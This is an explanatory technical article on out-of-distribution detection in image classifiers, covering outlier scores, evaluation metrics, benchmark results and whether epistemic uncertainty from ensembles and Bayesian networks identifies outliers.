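# Out-of-Distribution Detection, Classifier Uncertainty and Self-Supervised Learning

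## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector graded?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same kind of data as the model's training set. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, so the question is usually whether a picture belongs to any class on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which people upload selfies. A good system would reject a selfie instead of labeling it as a dish. In a self-driving car, the same ability would let the software hand control to the driver when something unfamiliar appears on the road.

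The term "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2017, according to Yang and colleagues, but the concern is older. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in anomaly detection back to 1969. With deep learning, the classifier itself became an easy source of warning signals, and most detectors take those signals from a network already trained for another purpose.

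### One picture through a classifier

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. A common classifier for it is ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network.

Suppose the picture shows a frog. The network's layers turn the pixels into a vector of 512 numbers, the *features*, written $h(x)$ for a picture $x$. The final layer then computes one raw score per class, a *logit*, by weighting the features and adding a constant:

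$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

The *softmax* function turns the ten logits into ten probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the prediction.

The softmax has no way to express "none of these". Given a photograph of a house number, the classifier still produces ten logits, the softmax still divides a total of one among the ten classes, and one class gets the largest share. Even the least confident possible output, 10% for each class, means that the image is equally likely to be any of the ten, which is false because a house number is none of them.

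In practice the output is rarely that flat. The exponential turns small differences between logits into large ratios between probabilities, so a logit that exceeds another by 4 gets about 55 times its probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

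### In-distribution data, outliers and shifts

*In-distribution data* come from the same source and classes as the training set. An *outlier*, or out-of-distribution input, comes from a different source or class, and in most of these experiments it belongs to no training class. Textbook machine learning relies on the "closed-world assumption" that outliers never appear.

Data can differ from a training set in two ways. A *semantic shift* introduces classes that the training set lacked, while a *covariate shift* changes how things look but not their correct class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle seen by a system that has no concept of one, and covariate shift with driving at night, when the objects are familiar but the light is not. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is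 the label, covariate shift changes only the distribution $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ and, as a result, $P(X)$.

Standard benchmarks test for semantic shift, meaning inputs from classes that are absent from the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, that even the founding papers had not defined "out-of-distribution" mathematically, and they supplied a definition. Roughly, a distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Their example is a photograph of a car, when the training dataset contains labelled animals. They treat a blurred dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog. They also ran a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector has to accept blurred or restyled pictures of known classes and still flag the unknown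 ones. Every method they tried performed considerably worse on this test.

Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual *near outliers* come from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, such as apples and bottles. Both collections are subsets of one larger set of web pictures, so little besides the class changes. The usual *far outliers* include SVHN, a set of house-number images from street photographs, which differ in both class and overall look. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, made the same distinction, with only semantic shift in the near sets and obvious covariate shift as well in the far sets. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same pairings. These pairings are conventions, however, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection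 Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which sorted the outlier sets by measured distance, put SVHN in a middle group, with textures and scenery farther out.

### Four standard outlier scores

A detector gives each input an *outlier score* and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. Some papers use the opposite sign and report a "confidence" that is high for normal inputs. In the formulas that follow, a high score means the input is probably an outlier.

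**Maximum softmax probability.** This is the historical baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel. It takes the probability of the top class and reads a low value as a warning:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The top probability can still work as a detection score despite the 91% on random noise, because the score only has to rank inputs correctly. Real digits tend to get top probabilities even closer to 100%. In the same noise experiment, a randomly chosen digit got a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as measures of confidence but still surprisingly useful for comparing inputs.

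**Energy.** Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax exactly as it was, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. Take an invented classifier with three classes. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 97.6%, and so do logits of 1, −3 and −4. The overall level of the logits has vanished. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

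$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

(The general form has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) The two invented inputs now have different energies, −6.02 and −1.02, and the second looks more like an outlier. Liu and colleagues also show a real pair, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number. Their top probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The softmax and energy scores are related by $\log \max_c p(c \mid x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$. In-distribution inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so the two terms partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable the input itself is. This argument seems weaker, because the ordinary training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and so never directly fixes the overall level of the logits, which is the information that energy adds.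 The main reason to use energy is that it often works.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back a step, from the logits to the features. Their reason was that a softmax can be very confident about an input that lies far from all the training data, so long as it also lies far from the boundary between two classes. They treated the training features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre $\mu_c$ and gave all the clouds one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, measured in units of that variation:

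$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score therefore gives heavy weight to deviations along directions in which the training features hardly vary. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the softmax baseline detected 32% of house-number images and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Making a small change to each input's pixels and using a weighted combination of scores from all the network's layers raised the Mahalanobis detection rate to 96%.

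**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Real features need not form Gaussian clouds, and when Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for it, the features failed. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

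$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. On the same network, with thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, this score accepted an average of 29% of outliers across five outlier sets, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Which score did better depended on the outlier set. Mahalanobis distance accepted far fewer outliers than this score on house numbers (9% against 28%) but far more on photographs of scenery (84% against 48%).

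The first two scores come from the logits and the last two from the features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its critique of the field on this division. The two kinds of score fail differently, but neither can detect an outlier whose features match a frog's, because the network computes logits from features and the logits will match too. An input can also have unusual features but ordinary logits, since the network reduces 512 features to ten logits. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 current detectors, of which five use the logits, ten use the features, two combine them, and four trim the network's activations or weights before computing an energy-like score.

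A flat softmax is a sign of *label uncertainty*, which is doubt about which known class is right. This differs from doubt about whether any known class is right. Neither corresponds exactly to the statisticians' distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training data would remove.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers grade a detector by running it on in-distribution test images and outliers, then measuring how well its scores separate the two groups. They usually summarize the separation with two numbers.

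*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. This probability equals the "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the fraction of outliers caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies.

In an invented example, four in-distribution inputs score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and four outliers score 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Pairing each outlier with each in-distribution input gives sixteen pairs. The outliers at 0.40 and 0.60 score higher than all four in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.20 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.08 scores higher than two. The outlier scores higher, as it should, in thirteen of the sixteen pairs, so the AUROC is 81%.

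*FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, instead uses a fixed threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of outliers that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. The invented example has only four in-distribution inputs, so the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold just above 0.30. It then also accepts the outliers at 0.08 and 0.20, which are half of the outliers. Its FPR95 is therefore 50%, a poor result even though its AUROC of 81% sounds respectable.

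FPR95 can improve while AUROC gets worse. When Liu and colleagues switched from the softmax score to the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the FPR95 on images of house numbers improved from 48% to 36%, but the AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

Most papers call the in-distribution class positive, so a false positive is an outlier accepted as normal. Zhang and colleagues call the outliers positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. FPR95 figures from the two conventions are therefore not comparable, but AUROC is the same under both.

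Neither number depends on how rare outliers are, though their rarity matters to a user of the system. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 33% over six outlier sets. If one input in a hundred were an outlier, a detector with that FPR95 would catch 67 of the 100 outliers in 10,000 inputs and also flag 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs, so only about one in eight flagged inputs would be an outlier.

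Zhang and colleagues put some 40 methods through the same tests. These are their AUROC figures, in percent, for the four standard scores, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes:

| Score | Read from | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | logits | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
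| Energy | logits | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | features | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

Nearest-neighbour distance does best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the 2016 baseline on ImageNet's near outliers, where Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is "no single winner". Anyone who claims that one way of training beats another at outlier detection therefore has to say which score they used, since a different score on the same two networks might reverse the result.

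Mahalanobis distance performs far below the 96% reported in 2018. Tuning may partly explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues list the 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues among those that chose their settings using test samples, including outliers, which inflates a method's results. However, Lee and colleagues reported that performance held up when they tuned on in-distribution data alone. It is safer to tune on outliers whose classes do not appear in the test, and to set the threshold from in-distribution data only.

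### Ways of training

The discussion so far has assumed a network trained on human labels. *Self-supervised learning* instead uses an automatic procedure to create training targets from the raw data, and the network learns useful features by learning to predict them. Four kinds are relevant here.

- In *transformation prediction*, the procedure alters a picture in a known way, for instance by turning it, and the network has to say which alteration it was.
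- In *contrastive learning*, the network pulls altered copies of one picture together in feature space and pushes other pictures away. *A Survey on Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2020) calls the altered copy the positive sample and the other pictures the negatives.
- In *self-distillation*, the network learns to match the output of a second copy of itself that receives a different view of the same picture, with no negatives. DINO is the best-known example, and *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) spells out the name: self-distillation with no labels.
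- In *masked image modelling*, the network fills in hidden patches. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75% of each picture and trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels.

Some contrastive learning uses class labels. A supervised version trains the network to give similar representations to all pictures of the same class, and Sun and colleagues used that version for their strongest results.

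Some experiments also train the model on a separate set of known outliers so that it learns to flag unfamiliar ones, a method called *outlier exposure*. This can greatly improve detection. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with web images as outliers, the average FPR95 of the energy score fell from 33% to 3%. One concern is that the training outliers may be too similar to the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets shared classes in the first version of OpenOOD, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

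In *one-class detection*, the training set has a single class, say pictures of the digit 3, and every other digit is an outlier. An ordinary classifier can't detect these outliers because a softmax over one class equals 1 for every input. This is a large part of why researchers in this area turned to training targets made from the data itself.

A network trained on one large dataset (*pretraining*) can be used for another task in several ways. With *frozen features*, the network's weights stay fixed and only its feature vectors are used. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on frozen features, normally with labels. *Fine-tuning* continues training the network itself. The outlier scores differ in how many labels they need after pretraining. Nearest-neighbour distance works on frozen features without labels, class-conditional Mahalanobis distance needs labels to find the class centres,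 and the softmax and energy scores need a trained classifier.

This makes the term "supervised" ambiguous. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained a linear probe with ImageNet labels on top of a frozen DINOv3, a large self-supervised model from 2025. They classify the result as a supervised model, alongside a ResNet-50 trained only on those labels. They tested the models on 655 outliers, all images that ImageNet's makers had wrongly given one of its thousand labels. The DINOv3 probe had the best FPR95 of the supervised group, 64.4%.

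## Does an outlier score measure how uncertain a classifier is?

Researchers often read an outlier score as a measure of uncertainty, which could mean doubt about three different things: which known class a picture belongs to, whether more training data would change the classifier's answer, or whether the picture comes from a different distribution than the training data.

These doubts do not always occur together. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog comes from the expected source, but its class stays uncertain however much data the classifier has had. A classifier may mislabel a sharp photograph of an unusual breed now but label it correctly after training on another thousand pictures. If the image shows a house number, no label on the list is right, and training on more pictures of animals would not change that.

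### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

*Aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty are two kinds of uncertainty about the label. Measuring them requires several classifiers that all fit the training data. One way to get these is a *deep ensemble*, which is the same network trained several times from different random starting points. Another is a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The training data turn the initial distribution, the *prior*, into the *posterior*, and each random draw from the posterior gives one complete classifier.

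The standard measure of doubt in a single prediction is its entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. Write $\theta$ for the weights of one member of the collection. The entropy of the members' average prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

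The aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies. The epistemic part is the *mutual information* between the label and the weights, which measures how much the members disagree. Raina and Schmah (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* that when the mutual information is high, we would learn a lot about which weights are right from the input's true label.

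Two members and two classes, cat and dog, are enough to show how this works:

| Member A (cat/dog) | Member B (cat/dog) | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction of two members is 50/50 if both predict 50/50, and also if they predict opposite answers with full confidence. In the first case both predictions indicate that the picture is ambiguous, while in the second the picture may be clear and the doubt is about which member is right. Mutual information distinguishes these cases, but no score computed from the average alone can. Most real cases are mixtures of the two. If one member predicts 90/10 and another 50/50, the total uncertainty is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 are aleatoric and 0.15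 epistemic.

Now suppose the picture shows an airplane and both members assign probability 1 to "cat". Every quantity is zero, so neither total entropy nor mutual information flags the airplane. The formula is working correctly, because it measures uncertainty about the label and neither prediction contains any.

### Why outliers look like a natural test

Supporters of testing uncertainty estimates on outliers begin from the definition of epistemic uncertainty. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) argues that outliers should have high epistemic uncertainty, because adding them to the training set would have lowered it. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) starts from an older result for regression models, in which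 epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. If uncertainty rises wherever data are scarce, then outliers, which lie where there are no training data, are the obvious place to check an estimate of it.

There is some evidence for this in small, controlled settings. Ancell and colleagues generated 40-by-40-pixel images, half of them pure noise and half with a bright spot, and trained a Bayesian network to predict the spot's brightness. Aleatoric uncertainty was high for empty and very faint images, where noise makes the brightness hard to determine. Epistemic uncertainty was low for the same images because the training set contained many of them. When the researchers added unfamiliar noise to test images or overlaid pictures from another dataset, epistemic uncertainty detected the change about as well as a network of similar size trained to tell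 real images from generated ones.

Sedlmeier and colleagues trained a program to move from the left half of a small grid to a target in the right half, then swapped the two sides. An ensemble whose members were each trained on a random part of the data was more uncertain in the swapped grid than in the original throughout 10,000 training episodes. Monte Carlo dropout, which varies its predictions by switching off random neurons, did not reliably separate the two grids, so the method of estimating epistemic uncertainty clearly matters. Outlier detection is an attractive test for people who develop such methods because epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth to compare estimates against, and outliers are easy to collect.

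### How uncertainty methods rank on outliers

The broadest recent comparison is by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), whose paper *probly* introduces a software package for uncertainty methods. They share the supporters' reasoning and call data from a never-seen distribution the prototypical case of ignorance. They tested 23 methods against a plain network. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50. The near outliers were two sets of unseen but similar classes (SSB-hard and NINCO), and the far outliers were wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and close-up images of textures. Each figure below is an AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs.

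| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Dropout | 77.3 | 78.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Bayesian neural network | 74.8 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
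| Evidential deep learning | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

*Credal* methods, which represent a prediction as a set of probability distributions, take the top places. The credal wrapper finds the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class, and its set contains every distribution within those limits. Its epistemic score is the highest entropy in that set minus the lowest. Hofman and colleagues built it from the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its lead comes entirely from measuring disagreement differently. Like the deep ensemble, it still misses the error when all ten members give the same wrong class a probability of 1, because the lowest and highest probabilities then coincide and the score is zero.

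The gains over the plain network are modest. On ImageNet's near outliers, the best method adds about three points, and 13 of the 23 methods score below the plain network. On far outliers, 14 score below it.

This table is hard to read as a ranking of epistemic uncertainty, because a method can evidently score well without representing epistemic uncertainty at all. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the logits by one number, chosen on held-out data to make the probabilities more accurate. Hofman and colleagues note that such calibration methods can capture only aleatoric uncertainty, yet temperature scaling beats the deep ensemble on ImageNet's near outliers, 78.8% to 78.3%.

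*Evidential* models do poorly. They try to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. The network assigns each class an amount of "evidence", and little total evidence means high epistemic uncertainty. Evidential deep learning scores below the plain network in all four columns, and the posterior network is barely better than chance on ImageNet. NatPN, a relative of the posterior network, scored 25.6% on near and 22.0% on far outliers for CIFAR-10, so it usually rated outliers as *less* uncertain than ordinary test images. NatPN also came last when Hofman and colleagues used uncertainty to decide which CIFAR-10 predictions to withhold, so it may have been a poor network in general. Hofman and colleagues think the evidential results support earlier criticism that these models do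 not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

The same paper includes a more direct test of whether more data would change the answer. In *active learning*, a program repeatedly picks unlabelled examples, people label them, and the classifier trains again. Epistemic uncertainty should be the ideal guide to which examples to pick. On a synthetic five-class dataset, a deep ensemble that picked examples by epistemic uncertainty had an average accuracy of 78.3% over the rounds. The same ensemble averaged 85.7% when it picked by total uncertainty, and a plain network with random picks averaged 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble averaged 84.3% with either kind of uncertainty, against 79.4% for the plain network with random picks, though some of that lead comes from an ensemble being a better classifier. Hofman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from one dataset. Even so, an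 uncertainty estimate that helps to spot outliers does not necessarily show where more data would help.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of method, since scores based on logits use label uncertainty as a stand-in for uncertainty about which distribution the input comes from. This should fail because some ordinary inputs have high label uncertainty and some outliers have low label uncertainty.

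To show the first failure, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but a picture of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, each of which has its own class. Human annotators in an earlier study had recorded every label that applied. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. They tested networks from a ResNet-18 up to a very large self-supervised model, DINOv2. The photographs with several labels come from the same source as the training data, but they had markedly higher uncertainty scores than other ImageNet pictures, and the AUROC for telling them from real outliers was only about 60%.

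The "striped" category in the texture collection shows the opposite failure. Networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on stripes as on real ImageNet pictures, and every logit score tested performed close to chance. A smaller experiment shows why. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks was nearly as confident on dogs as on trucks, and it labelled clearly visible dogs as trucks, because nothing had trained it to respond to them differently.

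Neither experiment shows how common these failures are, because each picks out the cases where the two kinds of doubt are most likely to differ. "Striped" is one of 47 texture categories, and the photographs with several labels are a selected part of ImageNet. In their broader test of 14 networks on three outlier sets, the softmax baseline had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. That is a lot of confident mistakes, but the figure doesn't separate one cause from another.

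They report a similar result for text, but it is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of 95.6% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and the model's confident answers may well be correct. The FPR95 of 82.6% on QNLI, which comes from question answering, is better evidence.

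Li and colleagues argue that a low value of $p(x)$, the probability density of the training data, is not enough to identify $x$ as an outlier. A detector needs the probability that $x$ is an outlier, which by Bayes' rule depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{outlier}) / p(x)$. Computing the numerator requires an assumption about what outliers look like.

Their example uses one number per input. In-distribution inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, outliers follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags numbers far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging larger numbers gives 92.1%, since the outliers lie to the right. A model centred far to the left of the data would produce this better ranking, even though it describes the data very badly. It is impossible to learn from in-distribution data alone, however plentiful,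 which side the outliers will fall on.

### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish as data grow?

A defender of the test could argue that the photographs with several labels are a problem because the test used total uncertainty, and that the epistemic part would work better. Ensemble members should agree that a cluttered desk is ambiguous, so its aleatoric uncertainty should be high and its mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, should be low.

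Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong measure of whether an input is an outlier. As in-distribution data increase without limit, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero. By that measure there would then be no outliers, even though inputs from outside the distribution would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian final layer on ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and outlier detection got worse, until it approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

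The argument has a gap, which shows up in the simplest Bayesian model: linear regression on fixed features. Let $n$ be the number of training inputs, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, $\tau^2$ the prior variance of each weight, and $M$ the average of $h h^\top$ over the training features. The epistemic variance of the prediction at features $h$ is

$$v_n(h) = h^\top \left( \frac{1}{\tau^2} I + \frac{n}{\sigma^2} M \right)^{-1} h$$

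If the training features vary in every direction, the term with $n$ eventually dominates the prior and $v_n(h) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, h^\top M^{-1} h$. Ten times the data then gives a tenth of the uncertainty for every input, house numbers as well as frogs. AUROC depends only on the order of the inputs, which this scaling leaves unchanged, so shrinking uncertainty does not by itself make detection worse. If the training features have no component along some direction, the uncertainty in that direction stays at its prior value however much data is added.

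Detection probably got worse in the experiment because of the score used. Li and colleagues plot the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic and label uncertainty. As the epistemic part shrinks, the score comes to reflect only label uncertainty. The comparison with a single network also implies a score of this sort, since a single network has no mutual information to rank by.

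In classifiers, mutual information can be low for a confident prediction even when the variance of the logit is large. With two classes and a narrow posterior, it is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,v$ (in nats), where $p$ is the average probability of one class and $v$ is the variance of the logit. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the prediction is confident.

Other experiments do not show the decline. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid, the ensembles' uncertainty about familiar positions fell during training but stayed below their uncertainty about the swapped ones. Raina and Schmah trained Bayesian networks on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and tested them on clothing, foreign scripts and letters. The average AUROC of mutual information rose from 87% to 90% to 95%. These training sets are small, and the networks also became better classifiers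 as the data grew, so the result does not show what would happen with unlimited data. It does show that detection can improve over a tenfold increase in data before any decline.

The same researchers found that on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images, mutual information averaged only 69%, against 91% for total entropy. They attribute this to the prior, which was a simple Gaussian for each weight, while the digit networks used a more flexible mixture. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not try both priors on the same data and the two experiments also differed in network and pretraining.

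*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) focuses mainly on the prior. It starts with a model that has only two hypotheses, functions $g$ and $h$ that differ at every input. Data from a small region are enough to establish that $g$ is correct, which removes all epistemic uncertainty, even at inputs nothing like the data. Epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be used to detect outliers in this model, even though the Bayesian reasoning is sound.

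Their opposite case is a *Gaussian process*, which places a prior directly on functions. A *kernel* fixes how strongly the function's values at two inputs depend on each other, and in the common RBF kernel this dependence fades with distance:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2} \right)$$

Suppose that the model has seen the function's exact value at one point. At a distance $d$ from that point the remaining variance is $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, as a fraction of what it was at the start. This is zero at the point itself, 63% at a distance of $\ell$, and 98% at $2\ell$. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and drops only near data, so in this model the supporters' intuition is correct. (Strictly, functions from this prior are so smooth that unlimited exact data in one region would determine them everywhere. With a realistic amount of noisy data, the uncertainty a few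 multiples of $\ell$ away hardly moves.)

So the thought experiment depends on the prior, not on having finitely many parameters as such. A model could be just a table with a separate entry for every possible picture, and a prior that treats the entries as independent. The table is finite, since there are finitely many digital pictures of a given size. Yet training on a billion photographs of frogs would leave the entry for a house number exactly as uncertain as before. Uncertainty about outliers vanishes when the training data determine the parameters that control the output on outliers, as they largely do in a linear layer shared by all inputs.

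Such a table is also useless, because it learns nothing about one frog from another. D'Angelo and Henning argue that, in general, the assumptions that let a model generalize also remove its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. On data with a known repeating pattern, they compared the RBF kernel with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel halved the error on held-out data, from 0.029 to 0.014, by extending the pattern beyond the training region. This also made it confident there, so its uncertainty no longer showed where the training data had been.

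Ordinary neural networks fall between these cases. A very wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. For standard architectures, D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel does not behave like a distance measure and that the prior uncertainty varies across inputs. In one test with exact inference on pairs of digits, a test digit had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing, which is the reverse of what outlier detection needs. Networks with cosine or RBF units came closer to the desired behaviour on toy problems. It is doubtful that this would carry over to photographs, because the link between the RBF kernel and data density is much weaker in high dimensions.

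Li and colleagues are right that epistemic uncertainty is different from being an outlier, as the two-hypothesis model shows. They also claim that Bayesian methods and ensembles get worse at detecting outliers as in-distribution data accumulate, but this is true only for some combinations of model, prior and score.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of classifier network becomes confident about inputs that are extremely far from anything it has seen. These networks are built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear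 function of the input plus a constant.

Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\delta$. There are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit follows a straight line:

$$f_c(\delta x) = \delta\, v_c^\top x + a_c$$

If class $t$ has the steepest line, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and the softmax turns this lead into certainty:

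$$p(t \mid \delta x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq t} e^{-\delta (v_t - v_c)^\top x \,-\, (a_t - a_c)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

In a hypothetical example with two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.2, the top probability is 55% at $\delta = 1$, 88% at $\delta = 10$ and 99.995% at $\delta = 50$. The only exception is an exact tie for the steepest line, which is why the result holds "almost always". *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces the effect to the outermost regions, which have no outer edge, so the same linear rule continues indefinitely. It also stresses that the theorem applies to ReLU networks, not to neural networks in general.

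Ensembling such networks does not solve the problem. Far enough from the training data, every member gives one class a probability of nearly 1, so the aleatoric part of the ensemble's entropy is nearly zero and only disagreement between members remains. The ensemble then flags the input only if the class whose logit grows fastest happens to differ between members.

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues proposed penalizing high confidence on inputs away from the data during training. For each such input, their method searches nearby for the point where the network is most confident and lowers the confidence there. Salehi and colleagues explain that without this search, forcing low confidence everywhere outside the data would take a great many samples. Hein and colleagues report that confidence far from the data fell sharply, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

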